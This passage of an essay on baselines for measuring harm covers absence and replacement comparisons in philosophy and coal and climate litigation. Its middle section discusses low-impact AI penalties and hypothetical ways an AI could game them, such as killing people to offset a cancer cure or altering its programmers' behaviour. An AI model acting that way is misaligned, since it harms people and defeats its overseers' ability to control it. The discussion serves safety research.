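With either of the longer absences, a no-harm rule lets the engineer destroy the entire system, since that would only return the village to zero. But the rule makes a separate comparison for each person, so the benefits to this village don't permit the engineer to flood the next valley.

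#### Parents

Under an absence baseline, parents get the most credit, because their children would not exist without them. Hubin and Lambeth observe that if the baseline is a world in which a parent never existed, the parent would have to treat a child extremely badly to count as making the child worse off. Their example is a father who sexually abuses his daughter and causes her severe trauma. If her life is worth 100 without the abuse and 40 with it, and never being born is worth 0, then by this measure he has benefited her by 40. The calculation also assumes that never being born has a value, which isn't obvious.

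Starting the absence at the child's birth doesn't solve the problem, because if the parent's place stays empty, nobody feeds the baby and it soon dies. Almost any upbringing then counts as a benefit. An absence that covers only the abuse correctly counts the abuse as harm, since the daughter would have been safe if her father had been out of the house. But this short absence permits neglect, because a parent who ignores a hungry baby for a day leaves it no worse off than if the parent had been away.

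#### Services that people depend on

With a service, a short absence can be the more lenient comparison. Suppose a town has a local bus worth 7 units a month to its residents. A new company offers a service worth 10, everyone switches, and the local bus closes. The company then cuts its service so that it is worth 4.

| Comparison | Monthly value to residents | Verdict on the cut to 4 |
|---|---|---|
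| The company disappears now | 0 | Benefit of 4 |
| The company never came to town | 7 | Harm of 3 |
| The company leaves the timetable alone | 10 | Harm of 6 |

If the company vanished today, the residents would have no bus, so even a poor service counts as a benefit. This baseline leaves out the company's part in closing the local bus service. If the company had never come, the residents would still have the local bus, and compared with that, the poor service is a harm. The residents would probably complain of a loss of 6, but neither absence baseline gives that figure. It comes from an inaction baseline on which doing nothing means continuing to run the buses as before.

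The accounting period matters too. If the company ran the better service for 20 months before the cut, it had given the residents 60 units more than the local bus would have. After the cut, they get 3 units a month less than the bus would have given them. Under a rule that adds up everything since the launch, the company does no harm for another 20 months, while under a rule that compares each month separately, the harm starts at once.

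A writer could close much of the loophole by calculating both a short and a long absence and using whichever leaves the affected person better off. The engineer then does a harm of 60 and the bus company a harm of 3 a month. But the winner of a fair competition also does harm, as under any rule that uses the short absence. The rule also doesn't count a parent's neglect of a baby as harm, because the baby fares badly in both absences.

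### An AI that nobody switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the absence baseline to restrain a powerful AI whose goal might be dangerous if pursued without limit. Told to filter spam, for instance, such an AI might shut down the internet. Instead of listing everything it must not do, they give it the objective

U = u − μR

where u is its score on the task, R measures how far the world has departed from one in which nobody successfully switched the AI on, and μ sets the weight of this penalty. They put an upper limit on u so that the AI can't make up for an enormous penalty with an enormous score.

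To give the other world a definite probability, they imagine that the signal that starts the AI passes along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the signal's arrival, and ¬X is its failure to arrive. The AI compares the futures it predicts given X and given ¬X. The designers can make X almost certain without affecting the comparison.

Even this simple arrangement doesn't produce a lasting absence. If the signal failed, the designers would wonder why and probably try again, so the baseline world would soon contain the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that further methods could exclude these later attempts from the AI's calculation, but they leave the details to other work.

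#### Comparing the two worlds

Every act eventually moves particles everywhere, so the two worlds will differ in countless ways that nobody cares about. Some trivial differences will also grow into large ones. In one of the paper's examples, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who chooses Alice over Bob partly because he ate apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice narrowly wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as a large impact, so they compare probabilities estimated in advance, when nobody could have predicted that apricots would favour Alice.

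They also describe each world by a long list of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The list would need millions or billions of entries, so that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. It has to leave out anything tied directly to the switch, such as the AI's own electricity use. One version of the penalty is

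R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where V is a possible set of values for the whole list, and the maximum runs over all such sets. Suppose the list had a single entry, whether the stock exchange closes higher on a certain day. If the probability is 0.50 without the AI and 0.53 with it, R is 0.03. If the AI takes over the exchange and guarantees a rise, R is 0.50.

This formula can understate the AI's effect when the list is long. Any exact combination of a billion values is extremely improbable in both worlds, so the largest single difference in probability can be tiny even if the AI has changed almost everything. Adding up the differences would avoid this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow other ways of combining them.

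Another of their measures treats an AI as having little impact if it is hard to detect afterwards, just as a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record is hard to detect now. The measure samples data from the future and finds ρ, the smallest proportion of that data that would make one hypothesis about whether the AI was switched on look ten times as likely as the other. This proportion is large for an AI that changes little. The paper sets R equal to ρ, which must be the wrong way round, because subtracting R would reward a conspicuous AI.

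#### Presence, and useful work

Armstrong and Levinstein point out that an AI can affect the world merely by existing, so they propose sealing it in a box so that people outside can't tell whether it is running. This is meant to make the world where the AI runs look like the world where it doesn't, except for differences that come from the AI's decisions.

The AI's work will eventually reveal that the AI exists. News that it had done anything might influence AI research, economic policy and philosophy. The designers could start with a very large μ, the weight on the impact penalty, so that the AI does nothing, and then lower it gradually. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI may go from doing nothing to doing something drastic, with no safe setting in between.

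One proposal exempts chosen results from the penalty. Suppose the AI must pick one stock out of a thousand, and a random process picks if the AI is off. The AI's world then has to resemble one in which the random process happened to pick the best performer, a 1 in 1,000 chance. The user gets excellent advice, and the penalty still applies to everything that would not have followed from a lucky pick. This protects against the AI gaining influence in other ways, but the advice itself may still be dangerous.

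The penalty is too broad for a no-harm rule because it counts improvements as well as losses. It is also too narrow because its list of measurements may not show which people lost. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge the risk that several AIs can have a large combined effect even if each stays within its own limit.

### From absence back to inaction

Arbital's *Low impact*, an online explainer page about AI alignment, describes unwelcome ways an AI could satisfy such a penalty. The AI could offset a cancer cure by killing enough people to hold death rates steady. It could also alter its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. They would have been puzzled and disappointed if the AI had never started, so an AI that succeeds makes a difference by pleasing them.

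One repair is to exempt everything that follows from the completed task. Arbital objects that this exempts too much. If the task is to paint every car pink, we want people to notice the colour, but we don't want the paint to consist of tiny machines that keep copying themselves. Both are consequences of the finished job, and separating them seems to require judging which consequences are good. Impact penalties were meant to avoid such judgements. Arbital more modestly suggests using the impact measure to decide which effects of a plan the operators should review.

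Choosing what to measure raises a similar problem. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that calculates that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact means the amount of matter displaced, killing everyone on Earth would count as trivial compared with that shift. They conclude that a useful measure has to reflect what people care about.

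Later researchers mostly replaced the missing agent with an idle one, which is much easier to simulate because the simulator needs only a null action. Some researchers also stopped comparing whole histories; the attainable utility measure, for example, normally uses the stepwise baseline. For comparisons that still run from the start, Naiff and Goel use the term "initial inaction baseline" both when nobody turned the AI on and when it outputs an empty string.

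For software that has no effect until it produces output, the absence and inaction baselines may give nearly the same result. They differ for the robot in the hospital corridor, because it blocks the stretcher even when it does nothing. To count the delay as harm, the designer has to remove the robot from the baseline simulation.

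## The replacement actor as the baseline

If the robot were missing from the hospital corridor, the hospital would probably send a porter with a trolley, which might block the stretcher just as badly. The replacement baseline takes the porter into account. It often gives the most realistic estimate of what would change if the agent withdrew, but it also supports the familiar excuse that someone else would have done the same harm.

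### The weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation: *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003) discusses a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he points out, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he turned it down. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way, and the argument also appears in court rulings and company policies.

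Glover notes that the excuse "someone else would do it anyway" would also cover a hired killer, a gas chamber supervisor at Bergen-Belsen or a torturer for the South African police, since somebody will always be willing to do those jobs. Most people wouldn't take the argument seriously in those cases, yet anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

Glover rejects the reply that asks what would happen if everybody did the same, because the answer depends on how we describe the act. If all scientists worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But if the only ones who did so were those whose jobs an equally qualified person would otherwise have taken, the result would be no worse than if they had refused. Insisting on a description that leaves out what other people will do can be disastrous. A country might disarm because it would be best if every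 country did, and its armed neighbours might then destroy it.

Glover prefers to look for consequences that the excuse overlooks:

- A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, whereas the other candidates probably don't choose their work for its social value.
- If he takes the job, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly improve the moral climate in science, and he can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.
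- If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can, he has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.
- Small effects can feed on themselves in what Glover calls a spiral. When fewer people buy a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and even fewer people buy it.

These considerations often defeat the excuse, but not always. If the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and has almost no chance of finding other work, Glover thinks we should accept the excuse unless the side effects tip the balance against it. He considers absolute prohibitions as an alternative, but the list would be enormous and we would have no principle for deciding what to put on it. He also rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, that evil may come into the world but not through me. In his view, people who follow it keep their own hands clean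 while others suffer for it. He adds that when the excuse is sound, it may be better not to publicise the fact.

Most of the side effects Glover discusses don't count under a no-harm rule. The scientist's self-disgust matters only if it changes what happens to the people his weapons would hurt. The useful research he could have done doesn't count either, because the replacement baseline removes him altogether. A rule with this baseline is therefore more lenient towards him than Glover is.

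### Calculating the harm

Let *h* be the victim's loss if the agent acts, compared with a world in which nobody does. If the agent were missing, a substitute would appear with probability *p* and cost the victim *r*. The expected harm is then

harm = h − p × r

If *h* and *r* are both 100 and *p* is 0.9, the harm is 100 − 90 = 10. If nobody would have taken the agent's place, the harm is 100, as under the absence baseline. If an equally harmful substitute was certain to appear, the harm is zero. A rule that ignores harms below 15 would permit the agent to inflict a loss of 100 on the victim when *p* is 0.9.

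This formula allows likely gains to cancel unlikely losses. If the substitute would have been worse, with *r* at 150, the result is 100 − 135 = −35, a benefit. The formula of Richens and colleagues counts gains and losses separately. Nine times out of ten, the victim is 50 better off than with the substitute, for an expected benefit of 45. One time out of ten, nobody else would have come and the victim is 100 worse off, for an expected harm of 10. A rule that limits expected harm may therefore forbid an act that the simpler formula counts as a benefit.

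### Ten suppliers

Suppose ten companies each supply a tenth of a poison, and each share causes the victim a loss of 10. If one company withdrew, any of the other nine might supply its share instead. Even if each of the nine had only a 50% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all nine would refuse is 1 in 512. Under the replacement baseline, each company's expected harm is therefore 10 × 1/512, or about 0.02. The ten harms add up to about 0.2, although the victim loses 100.

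With one potential substitute instead of nine, each share would count as a harm of 5. The more companies are willing to sell the poison, the less harm any of them does on this measure.

The calculation holds the behavior of the other nine companies fixed, but a regulator may be writing the rule for all ten. If the rule permits the sale because *p* is high, all ten keep selling and *p* stays high. If it forbids the sale and they all obey, *p* falls to zero and any sale would count as a harm of 10. Each policy produces the value of *p* that justifies it, so the regulator can't use the replacement baseline to choose between them.

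### Better and worse substitutes

A no-harm rule with this baseline permits an act whenever *h* is no greater than *p* × *r*. A torturer who inflicts 95 units of pain therefore counts as benefiting the victim by 5 units if a colleague would certainly have inflicted 100. The nearest-alternative baseline lets agents excuse themselves by pointing to worse things they had in mind, whereas this one lets them point to someone else's cruelty. An employer could therefore make any torturer count as benefiting the victim by keeping a crueller one in reserve.

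Being less harmful than the substitute is sometimes a good defence. Glover discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a traveller finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If he shoots one himself, the soldiers will free the rest. Nineteen captives survive, and the one he shoots would have died anyway. Glover thinks the traveller should accept, while Williams thinks this is not obvious. But this comparison of harms ignores motives, so it also permits someone to take the torturer's job because he enjoys it, as long as he does less harm than the substitute would.

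The replacement baseline can also forbid useful work. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If someone else would probably have taken the job, the surgeon's true impact is less than 100 lives. It can even be negative if, to use invented figures, a mediocre surgeon saves 80% of patients who would die without an operation and a better applicant would have saved 90%.

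If the post would otherwise have stayed empty, the mediocre surgeon raises each patient's chance of survival by 80 percentage points. If the better applicant would certainly have filled it, the mediocre surgeon lowers that chance by 10 points, so a no-harm rule forbids her to take the job. If the better applicant would have filled it with probability *p*, the expected harm is 0.9*p* − 0.8, which is above zero once *p* exceeds about 0.89.

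Some philosophers accept a similar conclusion about real careers. *Beneficent Retirement and Academic Successorships* (2020) reports Saul Smilansky's argument that the best thing many people can do for their profession is to leave it, because they can reasonably expect someone better to replace them. He adds that they would often lose much less by retiring than the people waiting for jobs lose by being out of work.

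Lang (2014), in *Jobs, Institutions, and Beneficial Retirement*, replies that such jobs are also careers that can offer people security, not just positions for serving the profession's goals as well as possible. This may justify the surgeon's decision to stay, but it doesn't change her patients' chances. A rule-writer who agrees with Lang would need either an exception for competent work or a baseline that excludes the better applicant.

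### Rival gangs and a joint murder

A substitute can excuse an agent even under an inaction baseline, because other people keep acting while the agent does nothing. Immerman describes two rival gangsters whose bosses have each ordered them to kill a politician named Paul. The first kills Paul, knowing that the second, Rivaille, will do it if he doesn't. Paul would be dead even if the first gangster had done nothing, so on Immerman's account there is no harm. Removing the first gangster and keeping his place empty gives the same result, because Rivaille has his own orders and isn't a replacement.

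Immerman admits that this may seem counterintuitive. He compares it with the case of a rescuer who pushes a pedestrian out of the path of one car and accidentally into the path of another. The pedestrian would have died either way, and the rescuer seems neither to have harmed nor to have benefited her. Immerman finds it hard to see how only one of these cases could involve harm. He also considers whether the gangster could have warned the police, but counts staying silent as a failure to benefit Paul, not a harm.

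In Immerman's second case, two killers work together. One gives a witness a toxin that knocks him out, and the other then stabs him to death. The toxin would eventually have woken the witness in agony and killed him some hours later. Without the toxin, the second killer would have stabbed him while he was conscious. The losses below are invented, but their order follows Immerman's description.

| Who does nothing | What happens to the witness | Loss | What the comparison shows |
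|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | He is unconscious when he dies | 100 | This is the actual outcome |
| The poisoner | He dies of stab wounds while conscious | 130 | The poisoning is a benefit of 30 |
| The stabber | He wakes in agony and dies hours later | 160 | The stabbing is a benefit of 60 |
| Both | He lives | 0 | Together they did a harm of 100 |

Each killer benefited the witness, given what the other was doing. Immerman applies a group test to explain why the witness was nevertheless harmed. He considers how the witness would have fared if neither killer had done anything to him. He leaves open whether each act in a harmful set is itself harmful, and how to divide the harm between the people involved.

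The group test handles the ten suppliers, because the victim would have lost nothing if none of them had acted. The test has to be extended for the rival gangsters, because Immerman's version removes only acts that people performed, and Rivaille performed none. If we remove only the first gangster's act, Rivaille kills Paul. The test must also remove anyone who stood ready to act. A rule could then hold only the first gangster responsible, because Rivaille stayed at home.

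The same extension gives better results for the torturer and the surgeon.

| Agent | Replacement baseline | Group test, removing substitutes too |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten poison suppliers | Harm of about 0.02 | The ten together did a harm of 100 |
| Torturer with a crueller colleague | Benefit of 5 | Harm of 95 |
| Surgeon who displaced a better one | Survival 10 points lower | Survival 80 points higher |

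### Who belongs to the group

Parfit (1984) defends a parallel principle in *Reasons and Persons*, which Nefsky quotes in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. It holds that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. This principle is an addition to a no-harm rule, not an interpretation of one, since it condemns some acts that leave nobody worse off.

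Parfit illustrates the idea with a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but the thousand turns together cause severe pain. Later, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

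Parfit believes that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so he could say that each torturer adds a tiny amount to a thousand people's suffering. He still thinks it safer to appeal to what the torturers do together. Suppose only one torturer acts, and his victims are already in pain from natural causes. He presses the button once, with the same effect as if he were the 501st torturer. Many people think he does nothing wrong, but then they can't condemn each of the thousand torturers just for the effect of his own button press.

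Any principle about groups has to specify who is in the group. Suppose we add an innocent neighbour to the two people who murdered the witness. If all three had done nothing, the witness would have lived, so this larger group also fails the test. A natural restriction is to count a group only if the victim would have fared no better had only some of its members held back. This rules out the group that includes the neighbour, because the witness would have lived if only the two murderers had held back.

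This restriction also distinguishes the gangster from the unlucky rescuer. Without the first car, the rescuer would have had no reason to push the pedestrian, so removing its driver alone would have saved her. Paul would have died even if Rivaille alone had been removed, because the first gangster would still have killed him.

But several groups can satisfy the restriction at once. In *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, Barry and Øverland imagine Robinson, who lives on an island in a lake. Fifty-one people shovel garden waste into the lake, the water rises and Robinson drowns. If forty loads are enough to flood the island, twelve people would have had to hold back to save him. Any twelve would do, so each of the fifty-one belongs to a group that made the difference.

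The restriction fails for Parfit's thousand torturers, because nobody can say exactly how many would have had to stop before the victims felt better. Nefsky reports that Parfit later admitted his principles of membership exclude the acts he wanted to include. She asks why someone whose act makes no difference to a harm should count as part of the group that causes it.

Parfit also considers groups that are larger than needed. A thousand people have each poured a pint of water into a cart for wounded men, and the cart is full. Someone who arrives with another pint has no moral reason to add it, because it would only make the cart overflow. Parfit states this principle for benefits. Applying it to harms would restore the excuse, because an eleventh poison supplier who knew that ten were enough would have no reason to stay out of the market.

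Another approach defines the group by its members' intentions. According to Nefsky, Christopher Kutz holds that people share responsibility for a collective action if they intend to do their part in a joint project. This covers the poisoner and the stabber, but not competing suppliers or gangsters from rival organisations, who have no joint project.

### Reasons against an act that changes nothing

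Barry and Øverland argue that there can be a moral reason against an act even if the harm would have happened without it. Take Tom, one of the fifty-one people shovelling waste. A sceptic would say that Tom has no reason to stop, because Robinson drowns either way. Barry and Øverland reply that if a third party could save Robinson by imposing a burden on Tom, it seems permissible to impose a much larger one than an uninvolved bystander would have to bear. The sceptic has to deny or explain this, though Barry and Øverland don't claim that it refutes the sceptic's view.

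They propose that the strength of Tom's reason depends on how bad the outcome is and how likely his act is to be part of what actually causes it. If forty loads flood the island and fifty-one people shovel, that probability is 40/51, or about 78%. If a hundred people shovelled, it would be 40%. Tom's reason gets weaker as more people shovel, but it doesn't vanish as soon as the flood would happen without his load.

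Barry and Øverland reject a broader test, used by some legal theorists, on which Tom contributes if his act is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the flood. Tom and any thirty-nine of the others form such a set. But suppose Bill and Ben both throw rocks at a window, Bill's rock shatters it, and Ben's passes through the hole. Ben's throw was enough to break the window, so under this test he also contributes, although his rock never touched the glass.

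Their own test doesn't need a baseline for Tom, because the test is whether his waste was part of what flooded the island. But the replacement comparison still weakens the objection to his adding it, since they think it clearly matters that Robinson will drown anyway. Tom may add his waste if that is the only way to save another person's life, but not just to help someone tidy her garden. If his own load made the difference between Robinson living and dying, he could not add it even to save another person's life. If he digs up precious stones and has nowhere else to put the waste, he should share the proceeds with Robinson's relatives.

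This is a more plausible treatment of replaceability than the formula *h* − *p* × *r*. The gangster who shot Paul was certain to be part of what killed him, however many rivals were waiting, so the reason against shooting keeps some of its force. But Barry and Øverland limit their discussion to people who personally do harm through an unbroken physical process, so their treatment doesn't automatically cover the weapons scientist or a supplier whose customer administers the poison.

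Nefsky doubts that any appeal to fairness or participation can work if the act is completely superfluous. She imagines people pushing a car uphill, including a man called Small who has the muscles of a two-year-old. His pushing doesn't move the car any faster or make the work easier for anyone, so it is hard to see how pushing could be his fair share. She contrasts him with an ordinary pusher in a team with more people than it needs. The team could manage without that pusher, but the others would have to push harder.

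The weapons scientist resembles the ordinary pusher because the laboratory produces less if he stops and nobody takes over. His work is replaceable but not superfluous, so Nefsky's objection to group principles doesn't apply to him. It does apply to the thousand torturers, and for such cases she suggests showing that an act can play a significant part in an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. We would then no longer need a baseline for each individual. We would still need a comparison case to establish that the victims were harmed, but not to decide whether each person contributed.

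### Who the substitute is, and how anyone could know

Using a replacement baseline requires estimating both *p* and *r*. The statement "someone else would have done it" concerns only *p*, and it is often less certain than it sounds. 80,000 Hours promoted the replaceability argument when it started, but by 2015 gave it less weight. One reason was that when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often can't find a suitable substitute and leaves it unfilled. The organisation also warned against using the argument to ignore the direct harm a job does.

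Small errors in *p* matter most when a substitute is very likely. If *h* and *r* are both 100, the harm is 1 when *p* is 0.99 and 5 when it is 0.95, a fivefold difference between probabilities that an investigator could hardly tell apart. The figure for the ten suppliers is even less reliable, because it is correct only if they decide independently. A scandal that made one company withdraw might make the other nine refuse as well.

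The refusal itself can change *p*. Glover notes that someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell could make an enormous difference by refusing to go along with a wrong, though most people attract far less attention. An estimate of *p* based on a quiet resignation would therefore be too high for a public one.

A willing substitute may also be slower, less skilled or more scrupulous. Suppose a weapons project would do 100 units of damage, spread evenly over two years, and a new scientist would need six months to take over. Even if the replacement is certain, *r* is only 75 over those two years, so the first scientist does 25 units of harm.

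Hiring a substitute can also leave a vacancy elsewhere. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that a candidate who loses a post may take another one and displace someone there. The better surgeon may have gone to a second hospital and improved its patients' chances, so there might be no net loss across the two hospitals. But a no-harm rule compares outcomes for each person separately, so the second hospital's gain doesn't cancel the harm to patients at the first.

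The agent usually knows the market best but also benefits from a high estimate, so who should make the estimate is a separate question. Whoever makes it will need evidence for each part of the claim.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A substitute was available | A named competitor with the skills and capacity to do the work | Similar posts or orders that stayed unfilled |
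| The substitute was willing | A written offer, or a record of accepting similar work | A previous refusal, or a shared reason to refuse |
| The substitute would have done as much harm | Past results from comparable work | A slower start, less skill or stricter limits |
| The agent's refusal would not have changed anything | Earlier refusals that others ignored | Earlier refusals that led others to withdraw |

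## Replacement comparisons in courts, vehicle law and AI developers' policies

A coal company that says another mine would supply the same coal is claiming that *p*, the chance of a substitute, is close to 1, and that the substitute would do as much damage. Judges in several countries have had to decide how much evidence that claim needs and whether it would excuse the company even if true. Lawmakers make a similar comparison when they judge automated cars against human drivers, and so do AI developers when they reserve the right to relax a safeguard if a rival releases a dangerous system.

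### If this mine closes, who supplies the coal?

The US Bureau of Land Management approved four coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin, which would extend the lives of two mines that produced about a fifth of the country's coal. Federal law required the Bureau to compare the leases with a "no action" alternative in which it issued none. The Bureau concluded that without the leases, other mines would supply the same amount of coal, so the leases would make no difference to national carbon dioxide emissions. Judge Briscoe (2017), in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*, called this the "perfect substitution assumption" and ruled against the Bureau.

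The Bureau relied on government forecasts that demand for electricity would grow and that coal would remain its largest source. It also noted that many mines outside the basin could produce more. But it gave no evidence that they could replace 230 million tons a year, or do so at a comparable price. It did not examine the country's coal reserves, how fast companies could extract them, or how much more the replacement coal would cost.

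The price mattered because the Bureau expected the replacement coal to be more expensive. A forecast it relied on included a scenario in which delivered coal cost 52% more in 2030 than in the main forecast, and the country burned 16% less of it. The Bureau accepted that higher prices can reduce demand, but argued that overall growth in demand would outweigh this. Briscoe found no evidence that it had compared the two effects.

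Even slightly imperfect substitution would have changed the result. Burning the leased coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of US emissions in 2008. If other mines replaced 95% of the coal, refusing the leases would still prevent about 19 million tons a year, minus the emissions from whatever fuel replaced the other 5%.

The court rejected the assumption on two independent grounds. The record did not support it, and it was irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. Wyoming defended it by arguing that the replacement coal would come from elsewhere in the same basin at the same low cost. The court answered that the Bureau had never said so and had pointed to mines outside the basin. A concurring judge declined to join the majority's remarks on climate science but agreed about the economics.

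This was a narrow victory for the environmental groups. The court told the Bureau to revise its analysis but left the leases in place, and companies were already mining three of the four tracts. The Bureau could still choose the more harmful option if it disclosed rational reasons. The ruling permits a replacement comparison but requires an agency to estimate *p* instead of assuming it equals 1.

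### A substitute that may never appear

The New South Wales Land and Environment Court (2019) went further in *Gloucester Resources v. Minister for Planning*. The company wanted to dig an open-cut mine at Rocky Hill, mainly to produce coking coal for steelmaking. The mine's own operations and energy use would release about 1.8 million tonnes of greenhouse gases over its life, and customers burning the coal would release at least 36 million more. Most of the arguments about substitution concern these customer emissions, which accountants call *scope 3*.

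The company's economist, Brian Fisher, argued that steelmakers had few alternatives to coking coal and that India in particular would need more steel. He said that if Australian mines did not meet the demand, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. Emissions could even rise, he added, because not all those countries regulate mines as strictly as Australia does. Economists call this shift of emissions to other countries *carbon leakage*.

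Two other experts disagreed about future demand. Tim Buckley, an energy analyst called by a local community group, cited an International Energy Agency scenario in which demand for coking coal falls by 39% between 2016 and 2040. He thought new steelmaking methods might make the fall steeper. The other expert, Mr Manley, doubted that the world would achieve that scenario or that the new methods would spread widely during the mine's life. But both agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could meet current and likely future demand, including demand for coal with the same properties as the mine's.

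Chief Judge Brian Preston used this agreement to reject the leakage argument. If other Australian mines could supply the coal, there was no reason to expect production to move abroad. This is a good answer to Fisher's claim that the substitute would be dirtier, which concerns *r*, the damage a substitute would do. But it also weakens the case against substitution, because it makes a high *p* more plausible. A steelmaker that buys the same amount of coal from Queensland will release about the same amount of carbon dioxide.

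His other arguments concern *p* directly. India had taxed coal and tightened its pollution controls, and developing countries might follow Australia's example if it refused a new mine. Whether another mine could replace the lost coal would depend on supply, demand and price. Without evidence on these factors, the court would not assume that new foreign mines would replace Rocky Hill.

Preston then rejected the argument in principle. If a mine's effects are unacceptable, he reasoned, they don't become acceptable because some "hypothetical and uncertain" alternative might have the same effects. This comes close to rejecting replacement baselines altogether, but his wording leaves open what a court should do about a substitute that is neither hypothetical nor uncertain, such as a finished mine with spare capacity and a signed contract.

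Climate change was a further reason for refusing the mine, but Preston held that the mine's effects on the landscape, planning and the local community were enough on their own. Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources Case* lists cases going back to 2005 in which Australian courts or the federal government had accepted versions of the substitution argument, which critics call the "drug dealer's defence". After the ruling, the company gave up its appeal. Later in 2019 the state's planning commission rejected the argument when it refused another large mine, at Bylong.

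The English judge David Holgate reached a similar conclusion in 2024 about a proposed coking coal mine in Cumbria. According to Tobin in *Britain's approval of new coal mine unlawful, court rules*, the developer argued that demand for steel determined how much coking coal people burned, so a new mine would cause no net increase in emissions. Holgate called that assumption "legally flawed".

### Why the argument helped Shell

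The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) gave weight to substitution in *Shell v. Milieudefensie*. At the request of Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental group, a lower court had ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including its customers' emissions, by 45% between 2019 and 2030. The appeal judges cancelled the order. They agreed that Shell had a duty to help limit climate change, but they found no scientific consensus on the percentage that one oil company should cut. They gave substitution as an additional reason.

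Their argument began with the lower court's decision to let Shell choose how to cut its emissions. About a third of Shell's reported scope 3 emissions came from oil and gas it produced itself, and the rest from fuel that other companies produced and Shell resold. If total scope 3 emissions were 100 units, resale would account for about 67, so Shell could make the whole 45-unit cut by reselling less. The producers would still pump the fuel, another trader would sell it, and drivers would still burn it.

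Dutch law requires claimants to have a sufficient interest in the order they seek. In the Shell case, the court tested this by comparing the situations with and without the order. If the order would bring the claimant no benefit, the claim fails. This is a replacement comparison applied to the court's own order, and it doesn't determine whether Shell's conduct was harmful or wrong.

Shell's economist, Richard Druce, argued that if Shell resold less, other traders would quickly take over that business. His evidence was the 2001 bankruptcy of Enron, a major oil and gas trader. He found that the effect on the spot oil market lasted only a few months, and inferred that other traders had quickly taken over Enron's business.

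Milieudefensie replied that Shell is much harder to replace because its trading arm owns tankers, terminals and refineries, finances producers and insures customers against price changes. The group also compared Enron's margin of about $1 a barrel with about $86 for Shell. The judges were not persuaded, because the order would let Shell keep selling shipping, storage and finance to whoever took over its fuel sales, and because the $86 also had to cover Shell's exploration and production costs.

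The strongest evidence against Shell concerned production. Milieudefensie's experts cited research on what would happen if the United States stopped issuing new licences to extract fossil fuels. For every 100 units the country didn't produce, worldwide consumption would fall by 20 to 60 units. Other producers would therefore replace 40 to 80 of those units, a large share but well short of perfect substitution.

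The judges accepted that limiting production might reduce emissions, but they saw no proof that limiting one company's *sales* would. Other companies can take over a resale contract more easily than they can replace an oil field, and a policy covering the whole United States is on a different scale from an order against one seller. The judges also rejected as too speculative the suggestion that the order would discourage other investors.

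This distinction between production and resale is sensible because drilling and reselling are different acts with different substitutes, and a single value of *p* for "Shell's business" would hide that. The distinction also limits how far other oil companies can rely on the ruling. The judges said Shell's planned investments in new fields might conflict with its duty of care, but the claim before them concerned only percentage cuts.

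The three main rulings also differ in who had to prove what. The US Bureau had to support its own claim that the coal was replaceable, even though the environmental groups had given it no data showing otherwise. In New South Wales, the company had to support the same claim because it wanted permission to mine. In The Hague, Milieudefensie had to show that its order would achieve something, so uncertainty about substitution counted against it. When nobody can measure *p* precisely, the party with the burden of proof will often lose.

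The Hague court had been stricter with the Dutch government in 2018, in a case brought by the environmental foundation Urgenda. The government argued that its emissions were a tiny share of the world's and it couldn't solve the problem alone. As the New South Wales court recounts, the Hague judges answered that every state could then refuse to act because others had not, and nobody could sue all of them in one court. The ten poison suppliers present the same problem, since each does almost no harm when compared with the supplier that would replace it. The 2024 judges still accepted that every real reduction helps, but they doubted that the order in their case would produce one.

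### What the courts were considering in 2026

Milieudefensie took the Shell case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which is reviewing how the appeal court applied the law and explained its findings, without hearing new evidence. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the issues include how to assess effectiveness and causation when a claimant asks for cuts by a single company. Alliance News' *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) quotes Shell's lawyer, Freerk Vermeulen, calling court-imposed limits on individual companies harmful and "at the very best, ineffective". Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, similarly said a court ruling wouldn't reduce customers' overall demand for petrol, diesel or gas, the Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

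Milieudefensie expects an advisory opinion by the end of 2026 and a ruling in the first half of 2027 (*Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal*, 2026). In April 2026 the group began a second case, asking a court to stop Shell from drilling new oil and gas fields. The Enron example will help Shell less there, because a trader can take over a sale but can't pump oil from an undrilled field. Shell could still argue that other fields would replace part of the output, and both sides would then need an estimate of how much.

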